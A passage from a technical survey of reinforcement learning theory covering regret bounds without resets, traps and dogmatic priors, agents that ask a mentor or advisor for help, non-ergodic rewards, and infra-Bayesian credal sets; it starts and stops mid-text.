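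Zamir and colleagues' algorithm, which is optimistic rather than Bayesian, reduces the burn-in to $h^2S^3A$, or about 11,000 steps in the same example. If the agent knows the span in advance, the burn-in falls to $hS^3A$, or about 2,200 steps. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. They also prove that part of the difference is unavoidable, because any algorithm that doesn't know the span has an additional regret term of about $h^2SA$. When every action has a deterministic outcome, their algorithm's regret hardly grows with time.

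Another version of regret doesn't require the environment to be communicating. At each step, it compares the agent's discounted reward with the discounted reward an optimal agent could earn from the same state. Like asymptotic optimality, this measure doesn't count the reward an agent can no longer earn after falling into a trap.

### Dividing a continuing world into episodes

An agent with no resets can still divide its run into episodes of $L$ steps and plan only to the end of each one. Suppose a farmer can pick berries for a reward of 0.2 per step, or tend a tree for 30 steps without reward and then harvest fruit for 30 steps at 1 per step. Tending and harvesting averages 0.5 per step, but a farmer who plans in 20-step episodes always picks berries, because tending earns nothing within 20 steps. The farmer loses an average of 0.3 per step forever, even with perfect knowledge of the environment.

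Planning to the end of an episode costs at most $h$ per episode, because the worst it can do is leave the agent in the worst state instead of the best one. There are $T/L$ episodes, so the total cost is at most $hT/L$. Longer episodes reduce it, but they raise the learning cost in Osband and colleagues' bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

$$L\,S\sqrt{AT}+\frac{hT}{L}$$

The first term grows with $L$ and the second shrinks, so the total is smallest when they are equal:

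$$L=\sqrt{\frac{h}{S\sqrt A}}\;T^{1/4},\qquad \text{regret}\approx 2\sqrt{hS\sqrt A}\;T^{3/4}$$

The average loss per step then falls like $T^{-1/4}$. To reduce it by a factor of ten, the agent needs 10,000 times as many steps, and its episodes should be ten times as long. If regret grew like $\sqrt T$, the agent would need only 100 times as many steps.

This argument is heuristic, and it gives $T^{3/4}$ because it overestimates how much reward the agent loses while learning. Osband and colleagues' bound assumes that one wrong prediction can lose the agent up to $L$ steps of reward. In a continuing world with a small span, the agent can recover, so it loses only about $h$. Replacing $L$ with $h$ in the first term removes most of the penalty for long episodes. Episodes still can't be too long, because the agent keeps the same policy throughout each one, but a length proportional to $\sqrt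 T$ brings the total regret down to about $\sqrt T$.

Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, prove a bound of this kind with episodes of random length. At each step, their agent samples a new model of the environment from its posterior with probability $p$, and it discounts future rewards by $\gamma=1-p$. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, they set $p=\sqrt{SA/T}$, so the average episode lasts $\sqrt{T/(SA)}$ steps, or about 289 for six states, two actions and a million steps. The bound on Bayesian regret is about $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, where $\tau$ is an upper bound on the optimal policy's "reward averaging time", which is equivalent to the span. If $p$ stays fixed as the run gets longer, the average regret per step need not go to zero.

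Unlike UCRL2 and the method with dynamic episodes, this agent doesn't need to count visits to each state. Counting is useless in an environment so large that the agent rarely sees the same state twice. But the proof still assumes that there are finitely many states and that the true environment is drawn from the prior.

### An agent simpler than its environment

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) drops the assumption that the agent can represent its environment. The next observation may depend on the whole history in any way. The agent keeps only a summary of that history, which has $S$ possible values, and a table that estimates the total future reward of each action for each summary. It has no hypothesis about how the environment works. It adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimate after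 each step.

The bound compares this agent with a policy $\pi$ of one's choice, such as the best policy that uses only the summary. Instead of a mixing time, it uses the reward averaging time $\tau_\pi$. This is the smallest number such that, from any history and over any number of steps $T$,

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total reward over } T \text{ steps}]-T\lambda_\pi\Big|\le\tau_\pi$$

where $\lambda_\pi$ is the policy's long-run average reward. An agent that alternates between a room that pays 1 and a room that pays 0 never mixes, but its total is always within 1/2 of $T/2$, so its averaging time is 1/2. For the earlier machine that switches state once in 100 steps, if one state pays 1 and the other nothing, the averaging time is 25 steps. Parts of the environment that don't affect the reward don't matter. A television that changes channel once a week can take months to mix without affecting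 how long a robot needs to evaluate its route around the room.

The bound also needs a measure of what the summary leaves out. Dong and colleagues define the distortion $\Delta$ as the largest difference in the best achievable future reward between two histories that have the same summary. The future reward is discounted, and $\Delta$ covers every planning horizon of at least $\tau_\pi$ steps. The agent's regret relative to $\pi$ is then at most

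$$\Big(120\sqrt{SA\log(2T^2)}+5\tau_\pi\Big)T^{4/5}+3\Delta T$$

plus terms that grow more slowly or not at all. Here $S$ counts the agent's summaries, so the number of states in the environment doesn't matter.

The $T^{4/5}$ rate comes from the same trade-off as with artificial episodes. If the agent plans over a horizon of $L$ steps, its regret from learning grows like $L^{3/2}\sqrt T$, and its regret from ignoring later consequences is about $\tau_\pi T/L$. Both grow like $T^{4/5}$ when $L$ is proportional to $T^{1/5}$, so the agent lengthens its horizon as it gains experience. To compete with policies whose averaging time is ten times as long, it needs about 100,000 times as many steps. Dong and colleagues suspect that a better agent could need fewer, but they conjecture that in some environments every agent would need at least about 1,000 times as many.

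If the distortion is zero, the average regret goes to zero. Otherwise, the agent's long-run loss per step is at most $4\Delta$ relative to the best policy of any kind. In some environments, every policy that uses only the summary loses at least $\Delta$ per step, so no guarantee for such policies can improve on this bound by more than a factor of four. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound holds trivially once $\Delta$ reaches 1/4. The summary therefore has to be extremely good, because $\Delta$ is a difference in total future reward, while the loss is per step.

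The averaging time $\tau_\pi$ involves another assumption, because it has to hold from any history, including the ones the agent creates through its own mistakes. The theorem applies to any environment, but if one wrong move can permanently reduce what $\pi$ earns, $\tau_\pi$ and the bound are infinite, so there is no guarantee.

The simulated example is a service station. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs $0.50, whereas slow service is free but finishes with probability 1/2 at each step. New customers arrive much less often if any of the last dozen waited longer than one step. Always serving fast earns $0.50 per step, and always serving slowly earns about $0.09.

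A baseline agent that assumes a fixed arrival rate never switches to fast service. A second baseline, which tests whether a little more fast service would help, doesn't switch either, because slow service to just one of the last twelve customers is enough to ruin the station's reputation. The optimistic agent does learn to serve fast, although its summary records only whether a customer is present. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because the summary omits reputation. A good reputation is worth around $50 in future profit, so omitting it raises the distortion far above the level at which the theorem guarantees nothing. Dong and colleagues also used a hand-tuned schedule for lengthening the horizon. With the theorem's schedule, the agent took far longer to improve.

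### How small errors grow with the horizon

When an agent plans with a false model, a small error in the model can cause a large loss over a long horizon. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are always within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in total variation distance. After $t$ steps, its predictions about the state can be wrong by up to $t\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, its prediction of the total reward over $L$ steps can therefore be wrong by up to about $\varepsilon L^2/2$.

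For example, suppose a robot can take a cliff path that gives a reward of 1 per step or a safe path that gives 0.9. On the cliff path it has a 1/1000 chance of falling at each step, and after a fall it earns nothing until the next reset. In its model, the chance of falling is one in a million. As in the earlier lottery, this error adds only about 0.009 bits of log loss per step, so the model might well be the best approximation in the robot's class. With 100-step episodes, the cliff path earns about 95 on average and the safe path earns 90, so the robot is right to take the cliff path. With 1,000-step episodes, the robot expects almost 1,000 from the cliff path but earns about 632 on average, less than the 900 it would have earned on the safe path.

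If the robot could climb back up in ten steps on average, it would spend only about 1% of its time at the bottom, and the cliff path would be the better choice for episodes of any length. Because it can't, the consequences of a fall last until the reset, so the loss grows with the horizon.

Even when recovery is possible, some planning methods amplify the errors caused by a summary. Dong and colleagues show that some standard methods can lose almost $\tau\Delta$ per step, where $\tau$ is the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the summary and $\Delta$ is the distortion. With an averaging time of 1,000 and a distortion of 0.0001, the loss is almost a tenth of the maximum reward. Their own agent eventually loses at most 0.0004 per step in the same environment. The standard methods are given the environment's exact dynamics, so their larger loss comes from how they combine values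 across histories with the same summary rather than from a lack of data.

### The objection from continual learning

Some researchers think these bounds start from the wrong view of learning. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) object to four common practices: modelling the world as an MDP, usually with some form of ergodicity; aiming for a fixed result such as an optimal policy; judging agents by their expected total reward; and testing them in episodes. They argue that each practice makes the others seem natural. For example, if the tests have resets, there is usually an optimal policy to find, and an agent that has found it can stop learning.

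They base their argument on the "big world hypothesis" of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent. To such an agent, even a world with fixed rules looks as if it keeps changing unpredictably. The agent has to keep adapting, and it can't return to an earlier state to try something else. They point out that a reader can never go back to not having read their sentence. They don't accept average reward as a solution either, because without the communicating assumption a high average may only mean that the agent ended up in a good part of the world by luck.

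Elelimy and colleagues replace the MDP with any environment that gives probabilities for the next observation after each history and action. They don't distinguish between training and testing, and they judge the agent by how it behaves in response to its experience. They would like benchmarks without resets, and suggest limiting the agent's capacity so that even a modest environment is too big for it.

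Their replacement for ordinary regret is deviation regret. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with one fixed policy. In a shorter paper with the same title, Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret for not making that change as

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\phi,h_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\text{no change},h_t\Big]\Big)$$

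where $h_t$ is the history so far and $H$ is the number of steps over which to compare the two. An agent is "hindsight rational" for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them goes to zero. Ordinary regret compares the agent with a policy that could have led to a completely different history, but deviation regret always starts from the situation the agent is actually in.

This avoids any need for ergodicity, but it also makes the standard easier to meet. An agent that acts optimally within a trap has no regret while it is there. The comparison can also miss slow effects. In the earlier example with two routes, the agent used route A half the time, although using it a quarter of the time would have earned 0.025 more per step. If the rival takes longer than $H$ steps to respond to a change, the better mix earns no more within the comparison, so the deviation regret is zero.

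Bowling and Elelimy accept that the measure doesn't rank agents, since two agents meet different situations and each is compared only with alternatives in its own. They say that benchmarks may still have to use expected reward to rank them. They also argue that an agent can estimate what would have happened under a deviation by reweighting its own experience, as long as it acts randomly enough to sometimes take each of the deviation's actions. However, the agent must then occasionally take actions it would otherwise avoid, which is only safe if it can recover from them.

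## Counterexamples from environments with irreversible mistakes

Suppose an agent has to open one of two doors on its first step. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a room that gives no reward. Neither room has an exit. The agent has two hypotheses, that the good room is on the left and that it is on the right, and gives each a prior of 1/2. One of them is true, so this is the realizable case. Prediction is also easy, because the first reward shows which hypothesis is true and the agent's total log loss is one bit.

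Yet the agent's expected regret grows in proportion to time. The agent observes nothing before it chooses a door, so its policy amounts to a probability $p$ of opening the left one. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is $(1-p)T$ when the good room is on the left and $pT$ when it is on the right. The average over the prior is $T/2$ for every $p$, and the worst-case regret is always at least $T/2$. So realizability doesn't guarantee sublinear regret for an agent that acts, even when the truth has a prior of 1/2. The previous section's regret bounds don't apply here, because they assume either resets or a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state.

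*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The problem depends on treating the good room's position as a fixed fact that the agent doesn't know. If a fair coin toss instead determined the good room after the agent had chosen, the agent's experience would be identical, but no policy could have an expected total reward above $T/2$, so the agent's regret would be zero.

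### Which classes an agent can learn

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines traps precisely for finite MDPs. Let $V(s,\gamma)$ be the highest expected discounted reward an agent can achieve from state $s$, scaled by $1-\gamma$ to lie between 0 and 1, and let $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ be the highest it can achieve if it first takes action $a$. Both converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An action is safe if the two limits are equal, and leads into a trap if $Q$ has the lower limit. A mistake that loses 50 units of reward once is safe, because the scaled loss is at most $50(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.005 for $\gamma=0.9999$ and approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Opening the wrong door leads into a trap, because it forfeits all future reward at every $\gamma$.

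A class of environments is learnable if an agent can make its scaled regret approach zero in every member of the class as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The two-door class is not learnable, and neither is any larger class that contains it, such as the class of all computable environments. But some classes with traps are learnable. If the doors had a window that showed both rooms, the agent could spend one step looking and lose only that step's reward. This works only if looking is safe under every hypothesis. If the agent also gives some probability to the window being booby-trapped, the class is no longer learnable.

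Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in a countable class of environments, with or without traps. This guarantee is useless in the two-door example, because every policy is optimal once the agent is inside either room. To derive sublinear regret from asymptotic optimality, Leike assumes that the environment is recoverable. This means, roughly, that whatever the agent has done so far, the best it can achieve from a late enough point is almost as good as if it had acted optimally all along. The two-door example doesn't meet this condition, but a communicating MDP does if the agent's planning horizon keeps growing, because the reward lost while getting back to a good state becomes negligible.

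### Priors that forbid exploration

An agent could try to avoid traps by exploring only when it expects exploration to increase its total reward. A Bayes-optimal agent does this because it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior. Whether its caution is sensible therefore depends on that prior.

An agent can pull lever A, which gives a reward of 0.02 per step, or lever B, which gives 1. The agent knows about A, but it assigns only 1% probability to the truth about B and 99% to the hypothesis that B gives no reward and permanently breaks both levers. Pulling B has an expected value of 0.01 per step, so the agent pulls A. As in the earlier lever example, it never learns about B, so it loses 0.98 per step forever. This happens even though the real environment has no trap and the agent's prior includes that environment.

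The construction works for any policy $\pi$. Each environment in the class gets a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. The prior assigns a total probability of $\delta$ to the originals and the rest to the copies. While the agent follows $\pi$, each copy makes the same predictions as its original, so no observation changes the odds between them. The expected scaled reward after departing from $\pi$ is at most $\delta$, so a Bayes-optimal agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\delta$ from doing so.

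Leike and Marcus Hutter call such priors dogmatic. The second matching pennies player in the earlier example kept showing heads because it had a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter's argument concerns AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which is Bayes-optimal under a prior like Solomonoff's. Such a prior favors short programs, but which programs are short depends on the programming language, so a bad enough choice of language makes the prior dogmatic. Leike concludes that optimality measures built on this kind of prior are entirely subjective.

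He also shows that every policy meets a weaker standard, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If another policy beats $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that produces this history and then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that acts as $\pi$ does and 0 to any other, so the other policy does worse than $\pi$ there.

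A dogmatic prior is an extreme case, but a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring under a less contrived one. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or else never pays. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and each $i=0,1,2,\dots$ a probability of $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$, with a discount factor of 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once, at the start, has an expected value of

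$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$$

which beats the 0.5 it would get by never trying. Now suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will ever pay is now 1/103. A further attempt is worth at most $\frac{102}{103}\times0.45+\frac{1}{103}$, or about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the payments begin at step 200, it never finds out.

### What happens to agents that keep exploring

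An asymptotically optimal agent can't give up like this, and Cohen and colleagues prove that its persistence eventually ruins it. Their theorem applies to agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum (the No Heaven Assumption). Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognizable situation in which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would bring the event about with a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$.

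The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a robot is often on a roof but steps off exactly $n$ times and then never again. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the robot steps off for the $(n+1)$th time, and gives the maximum reward from then on. The robot never takes that step, so it observes the same things in both environments. In the second, whenever it is on the roof, it could step off and get the maximum reward from then on, but it never does, and the No Heaven Assumption keeps its actual rewards below the maximum by some margin. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the premise. The same reasoning, with an induction on length, covers sequences of several actions.

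Now let the event be the agent's destruction. If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, it survives $n$ attempts with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=1/1000$ and 10,000 attempts, this bound is about 1 in 22,000. The agent can escape this only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some means of destroying itself. They note that mental hospitals regard even a pen as such a means. The same result holds for an agent that is only weakly asymptotically optimal, provided that opportunities for destruction make up a positive fraction of all steps.

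One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

Posterior sampling has this problem in a simple form. Suppose staying on a cliff gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and the agent assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that jumping leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. The other 95% goes to the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and ends all reward. A Bayes-optimal agent compares an expected reward of 0.9 per step for staying with 0.05 for jumping, and stays. An agent that uses posterior sampling draws the hypothesis that jumping is safe one time in twenty, and jumps when it does. It learns nothing about jumping while it stays, so the probability remains 5%, and it has a 64% chance of jumping within 20 draws.

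The theorem gives no timescale, so an agent could in principle space out its experiments so widely that it would survive for longer than anyone cared about. The proof also requires the agent to treat every computable environment as possible, including one where the thousandth jump from a roof brings a very high reward. The theorem doesn't apply if a designer can rule out such environments, but doing so takes knowledge that the agent couldn't safely have collected for itself.

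### An agent that lets a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that gets this knowledge from a mentor. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward by its own beliefs, or lets the mentor choose. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but the designer has to trust it not to do anything disastrous. Mentee defers at step $t$ with probability

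$$\beta_t=\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

where $V_{m,k}$ is the amount of information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of the mentor's choices, and $\eta$ is a constant. The information can be about the environment or about the mentor's policy. Some facts only emerge over several steps in a row, so the terms with $k>0$ keep the probability up long enough for the mentor to finish what it started.

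Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If the expected information gain exceeded some fixed level infinitely often, Mentee would keep deferring and learn an infinite amount in expectation. Its probability of deferring therefore goes to zero. Its predictions about the results of the mentor's policy and its own both converge to the truth, and Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proofs assume that Mentee's prior gives positive probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its effective planning horizon stays bounded.

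This guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with the mentor only from Mentee's current situation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee may still destroy itself by generalizing badly when it acts on its own beliefs.

The two-door example shows this weakness. On the first step, only terms with $k=0$ appear in the formula, and their weights sum to $\pi^2/6-1$, or about 0.645. Mentee therefore opens a door by itself at least 35% of the time, whatever the value of $\eta$, and chooses wrongly in half of those cases. Even if the mentor always picks the right door, Mentee has at least about an 18% chance of ending up in the bad room.

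Mentee did well in a test where it had time to learn. Cohen and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. Dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 75%. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose on only about 6.7% of steps. Mentee was the only learning agent that had the mentor's help, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of that help than for Mentee's particular rule for requesting it.

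### Delegation to an advisor

Kosoy's agent can also let an advisor act for it at any step. She assumes that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some $\varepsilon$. Each of the agent's $N$ hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor, so the advisor's choices are evidence about the environment. Mentee's prior, by contrast, treats the environment and the mentor as independent.

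The agent uses posterior sampling, but it takes the best action under the sampled hypothesis only if every hypothesis it still considers gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because a single very improbable hypothesis could force it to delegate forever.

In the two-door example, one hypothesis is that the good room is on the left and the advisor opens the left door, and the other is the same for the right. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates, the advisor opens the good door, and the regret is zero. Always delegating does not work in general, because if no action is dangerous, an advisor who acts at random meets both assumptions, and an agent that always defers to that advisor never improves.

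Kosoy proves that the scaled regret is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and that the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, becomes 10,000 times as long, the average loss falls by a factor of ten and the agent asks for help ten times as often. The regret bound also contains the factor

$$\Big(N^6\,\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon+A\big)\,(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}$$

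where $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures the cost of mistakes that aren't fatal. For 100 hypotheses, two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is at least 2,700. Leaving aside a further constant, the bound then guarantees nothing for horizons shorter than about 55 trillion steps.

Kosoy (2017) had already proved a bound with the same rate in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. Cohen objected in a comment that the result seemed to cover only ergodic MDPs, because one step of the argument assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. He wrote that if the unreachable states were discarded, only one state might be left.

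The objection appears to confuse reachability from the start with ergodicity. Discarding states that the agent can never reach from the start changes nothing, since they can't affect it. Ergodicity requires that the agent can reach every state from every other. Here the agent can reach either room from the doors but can't get from one room to the other, and the theorem covers this case. The 2019 paper in effect answers the objection, since it opens with a trap of this kind and states that its bound doesn't require episodes or the absence of traps.

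The assumption about the advisor is a more serious limitation, and Kosoy calls it unrealistic for humans. In a world with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step until someone builds a defence, every delay risks a permanent loss. An advisor who never loses long-term value must therefore already know the best way to build the defence, but people would want the agent's help because they don't know this.

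### Asking for help in general decision processes

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and don't need the agent to hold a prior. The agent can ask a mentor which action the mentor would take in the current state, and then takes that action. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between the mentor's total expected reward and the agent's when both start in the same state. Under this definition, unlike in Mentee's guarantee, an agent that falls into a trap keeps accumulating regret. They prove that, without resets, both the regret and the number of queries can grow more slowly than $T$ in any MDP that meets their assumptions.

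Their proof begins with safety. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. By their definition, an algorithm avoids catastrophe if the number of queries it makes grows more slowly than $T$ and the gap in $\mu_t$ between the mentor's action and its own, summed over all $T$ steps, goes to zero. This is much stricter than requiring the average gap to go to zero. Earlier work by Plaut and others had provided such an algorithm.

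That algorithm never observes $\mu_t$, so its guarantee must hold for every $\mu_t$ that is smooth enough. Setting $\mu_t$ to the reward shows that the agent's actions earn almost as much as the mentor's would in the same states. Setting it to the probability of moving into any chosen set of states shows that the agent won't drift into worse states than the mentor would visit. Together, these two results limit the total regret, even if the agent never sees its rewards.

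The main assumption is local generalization. Each state is a point in space, and for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$d_{TV}\big(P(s,\pi^m(s)),\,P(s,\pi^m(s'))\big)\ \le\ L\,\|s-s'\|$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. The mentor's choice in one state must therefore be nearly as good a guide in a similar state. The mentor's policy must also come from a class that is simple enough to learn by standard measures.

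Local generalization requires that if the mentor turns left in one state and right in a state arbitrarily close to it, the two turns have almost the same effect in those states. A road where turning left is safe up to some exact point and fatal just beyond it violates this assumption. Plaut and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail when states are just physical positions, but argue that it should hold in a richer representation, where situations that call for different actions are far apart. Someone then has to supply that representation, which is itself substantial prior knowledge.

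They also argue that Kosoy's bound isn't a true no-regret guarantee, because it describes what happens as the discount changes, not as time passes. This is correct, but their own theorem also fixes the horizon in advance, and the worst-case environment may differ for each horizon.

### Learning in stages

Another approach needs no advisor but assumes that the world can be explored safely in the right order. It starts with a weak policy that has only a small chance per step of falling into a trap. After a while, a stronger policy takes over and uses what the first one learned to stay mostly safe. Still stronger policies follow. For example, if the first policy has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per step and runs for 10,000 steps, its total risk is 1%. If each later stage carries half the risk of the one before, the risk over all stages stays below 2%. But if every stage carries a 1%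 risk, the probability of disaster within 100 stages is 63%.

Children learn in roughly this way. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not their neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

So far this is a sketch of an assumption, not a theorem. It excludes the two-door example, where no earlier stage could provide the missing information. It can also be trivial, because for any learnable class the first policy can be the successful learning algorithm itself. To add anything new, the assumption would have to restrict the early policies, perhaps by limiting their computation. It's unclear whether the real world meets the assumption. For example, nobody can test theories of nuclear deterrence by starting small nuclear wars, so people have to rely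 on other evidence.

### When expected reward misleads

Even an agent that knows its environment perfectly faces another problem. Agents usually maximize expected reward, which is an ensemble average, but each agent experiences only one run. Baumann and colleagues point out that if rewards are non-ergodic, the time average over that run can differ from the ensemble average.

Baumann and colleagues begin with a delivery robot. A direct route earns 90 points per trip, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route earns 80. The direct route has the higher average for a single trip, about 89 points, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed. As on the earlier cliff path, a longer horizon corrects this choice. Over $n$ trips the direct route earns $8{,}910\,(1-0.99^n)$ on average and the safe route earns $80n$, so the safe route has the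 higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards. By one of their theorems, the direct route's rewards are ergodic in the long run, because the average over time for one robot and the average across many robots both go to zero. These two averages do differ in the two-door example, as they do in the two-coin process.

In the main example, a player starts with 100 and stakes a fraction $\alpha$ of their wealth on each toss of a fair coin, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth after $T$ rounds is $100\,(1+0.05\alpha)^T$, which is highest when the player stakes everything, and no horizon is long enough to correct this choice. After two rounds at $\alpha=1$, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are losses.

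The gap widens with time. One head and one tail multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so typical wealth falls by about 5% per round. After 100 rounds the median wealth is about 0.52 and only about 14% of players are ahead, but a few very large fortunes bring the expected wealth to about 13,000.

The problem becomes ergodic when we track the logarithm of wealth. Each round adds either $\ln(1+0.5\alpha)$ or $\ln(1-0.4\alpha)$ to it, regardless of earlier outcomes, so the average change per round over one long run equals the expected change. This average is highest at $\alpha=1/4$, where median wealth rises to about 186 after 100 rounds. For any stake above one half, typical wealth shrinks.

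Baumann and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also learned a policy that loses money in this game. They review three remedies, each of which performed better. One learns a transformation of the return from data, much like the logarithm here, and trains the agent on changes in the transformed return. Another adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the agent's objective. The third trains the agent on many consecutive rounds of the same choice, so that training includes the effect of compounding. Maximizing the average reward per step doesn't help, because it still takes an expectation over runs first.

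Maximizing expected wealth still makes sense for a fund that spreads its money evenly over thousands of independent tosses in every round, because such a fund grows by nearly 5% per round. The expected value is a poor guide for a single player who can't pool results with others and cares about how their own run turns out. Baumann and colleagues' remedies change what the agent tries to maximize, but they don't help an agent that has yet to learn which door to open.

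## Guarantees that replace single hypotheses with sets

Someone who has learned that a stove burns can avoid touching it without knowing how to predict the weather. A Bayesian hypothesis can't express such partial knowledge, because it has to give a probability to every possible observation. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, removes this requirement by letting each hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

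Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, set out infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They argue that an environment too complex for an agent to describe may still have simple properties the agent can exploit, and they wanted guarantees that assume only those properties. The best earlier result they found for Bayesian inference without realizability was Shalizi's, which relies on ergodicity.

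### A hypothesis about half the bits

Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence are always 0 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The corresponding hypothesis is a credal set, a set of probability distributions with no probabilities assigned among its members:

$$C=\{P:\ P(x_2=x_4=x_6=\dots=0)=1\}$$

One member of $C$ makes the odd bits fair coin flips, another makes them all 1, and others produce sequences that no program can compute. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of its members is also a member. An agent that believes $C$ chooses the policy with the best worst case:

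$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[\text{total reward}]$$

If the agent can bet on each bit, gaining 1 when it is right and losing 1 when it is wrong, it bets on 0 for every even bit and doesn't bet on the odd ones. It gains 1 for every two bits, whatever the odd bits are. Appel and Kosoy call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst member of the set "Murphy". The real environment doesn't have to be hostile, and the agent may earn more if it isn't.

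A Bayesian can sometimes learn such a rule too, as the normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor does. If each even bit is instead 0 with probability 0.9, independently of everything else, and the odd bits are still arbitrary, a credal set can express the rule directly. But Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, reports that nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictions for the even bits converge to 0.9 in this case.

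Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, motivates credal sets with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on either colour less if the ball comes from the unknown urn. A Bayesian who values money linearly can't value both bets less, because the values of the red bet and the black bet must add up to $100 for each urn. With a credal set in which the share of red is anywhere from 40% to 60%, each bet on the unknown urn is worth $40 in the worst case. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour raises this to $50. So an agent with a credal set can gain by randomizing, whereas a Bayesian always has a deterministic choice that is at least as good.

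### The betting example

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first part of Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, compares the two kinds of agent in a betting game. The game has two yes-no questions, A and B, and each answer is yes with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Omega, the predictor from the earlier example, asks one of the questions. The other player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1.

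Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bets affect neither the answers nor Omega's choice of question. Whatever question he hears, he thinks that one of the two answers has a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects a bet on that answer to earn at least

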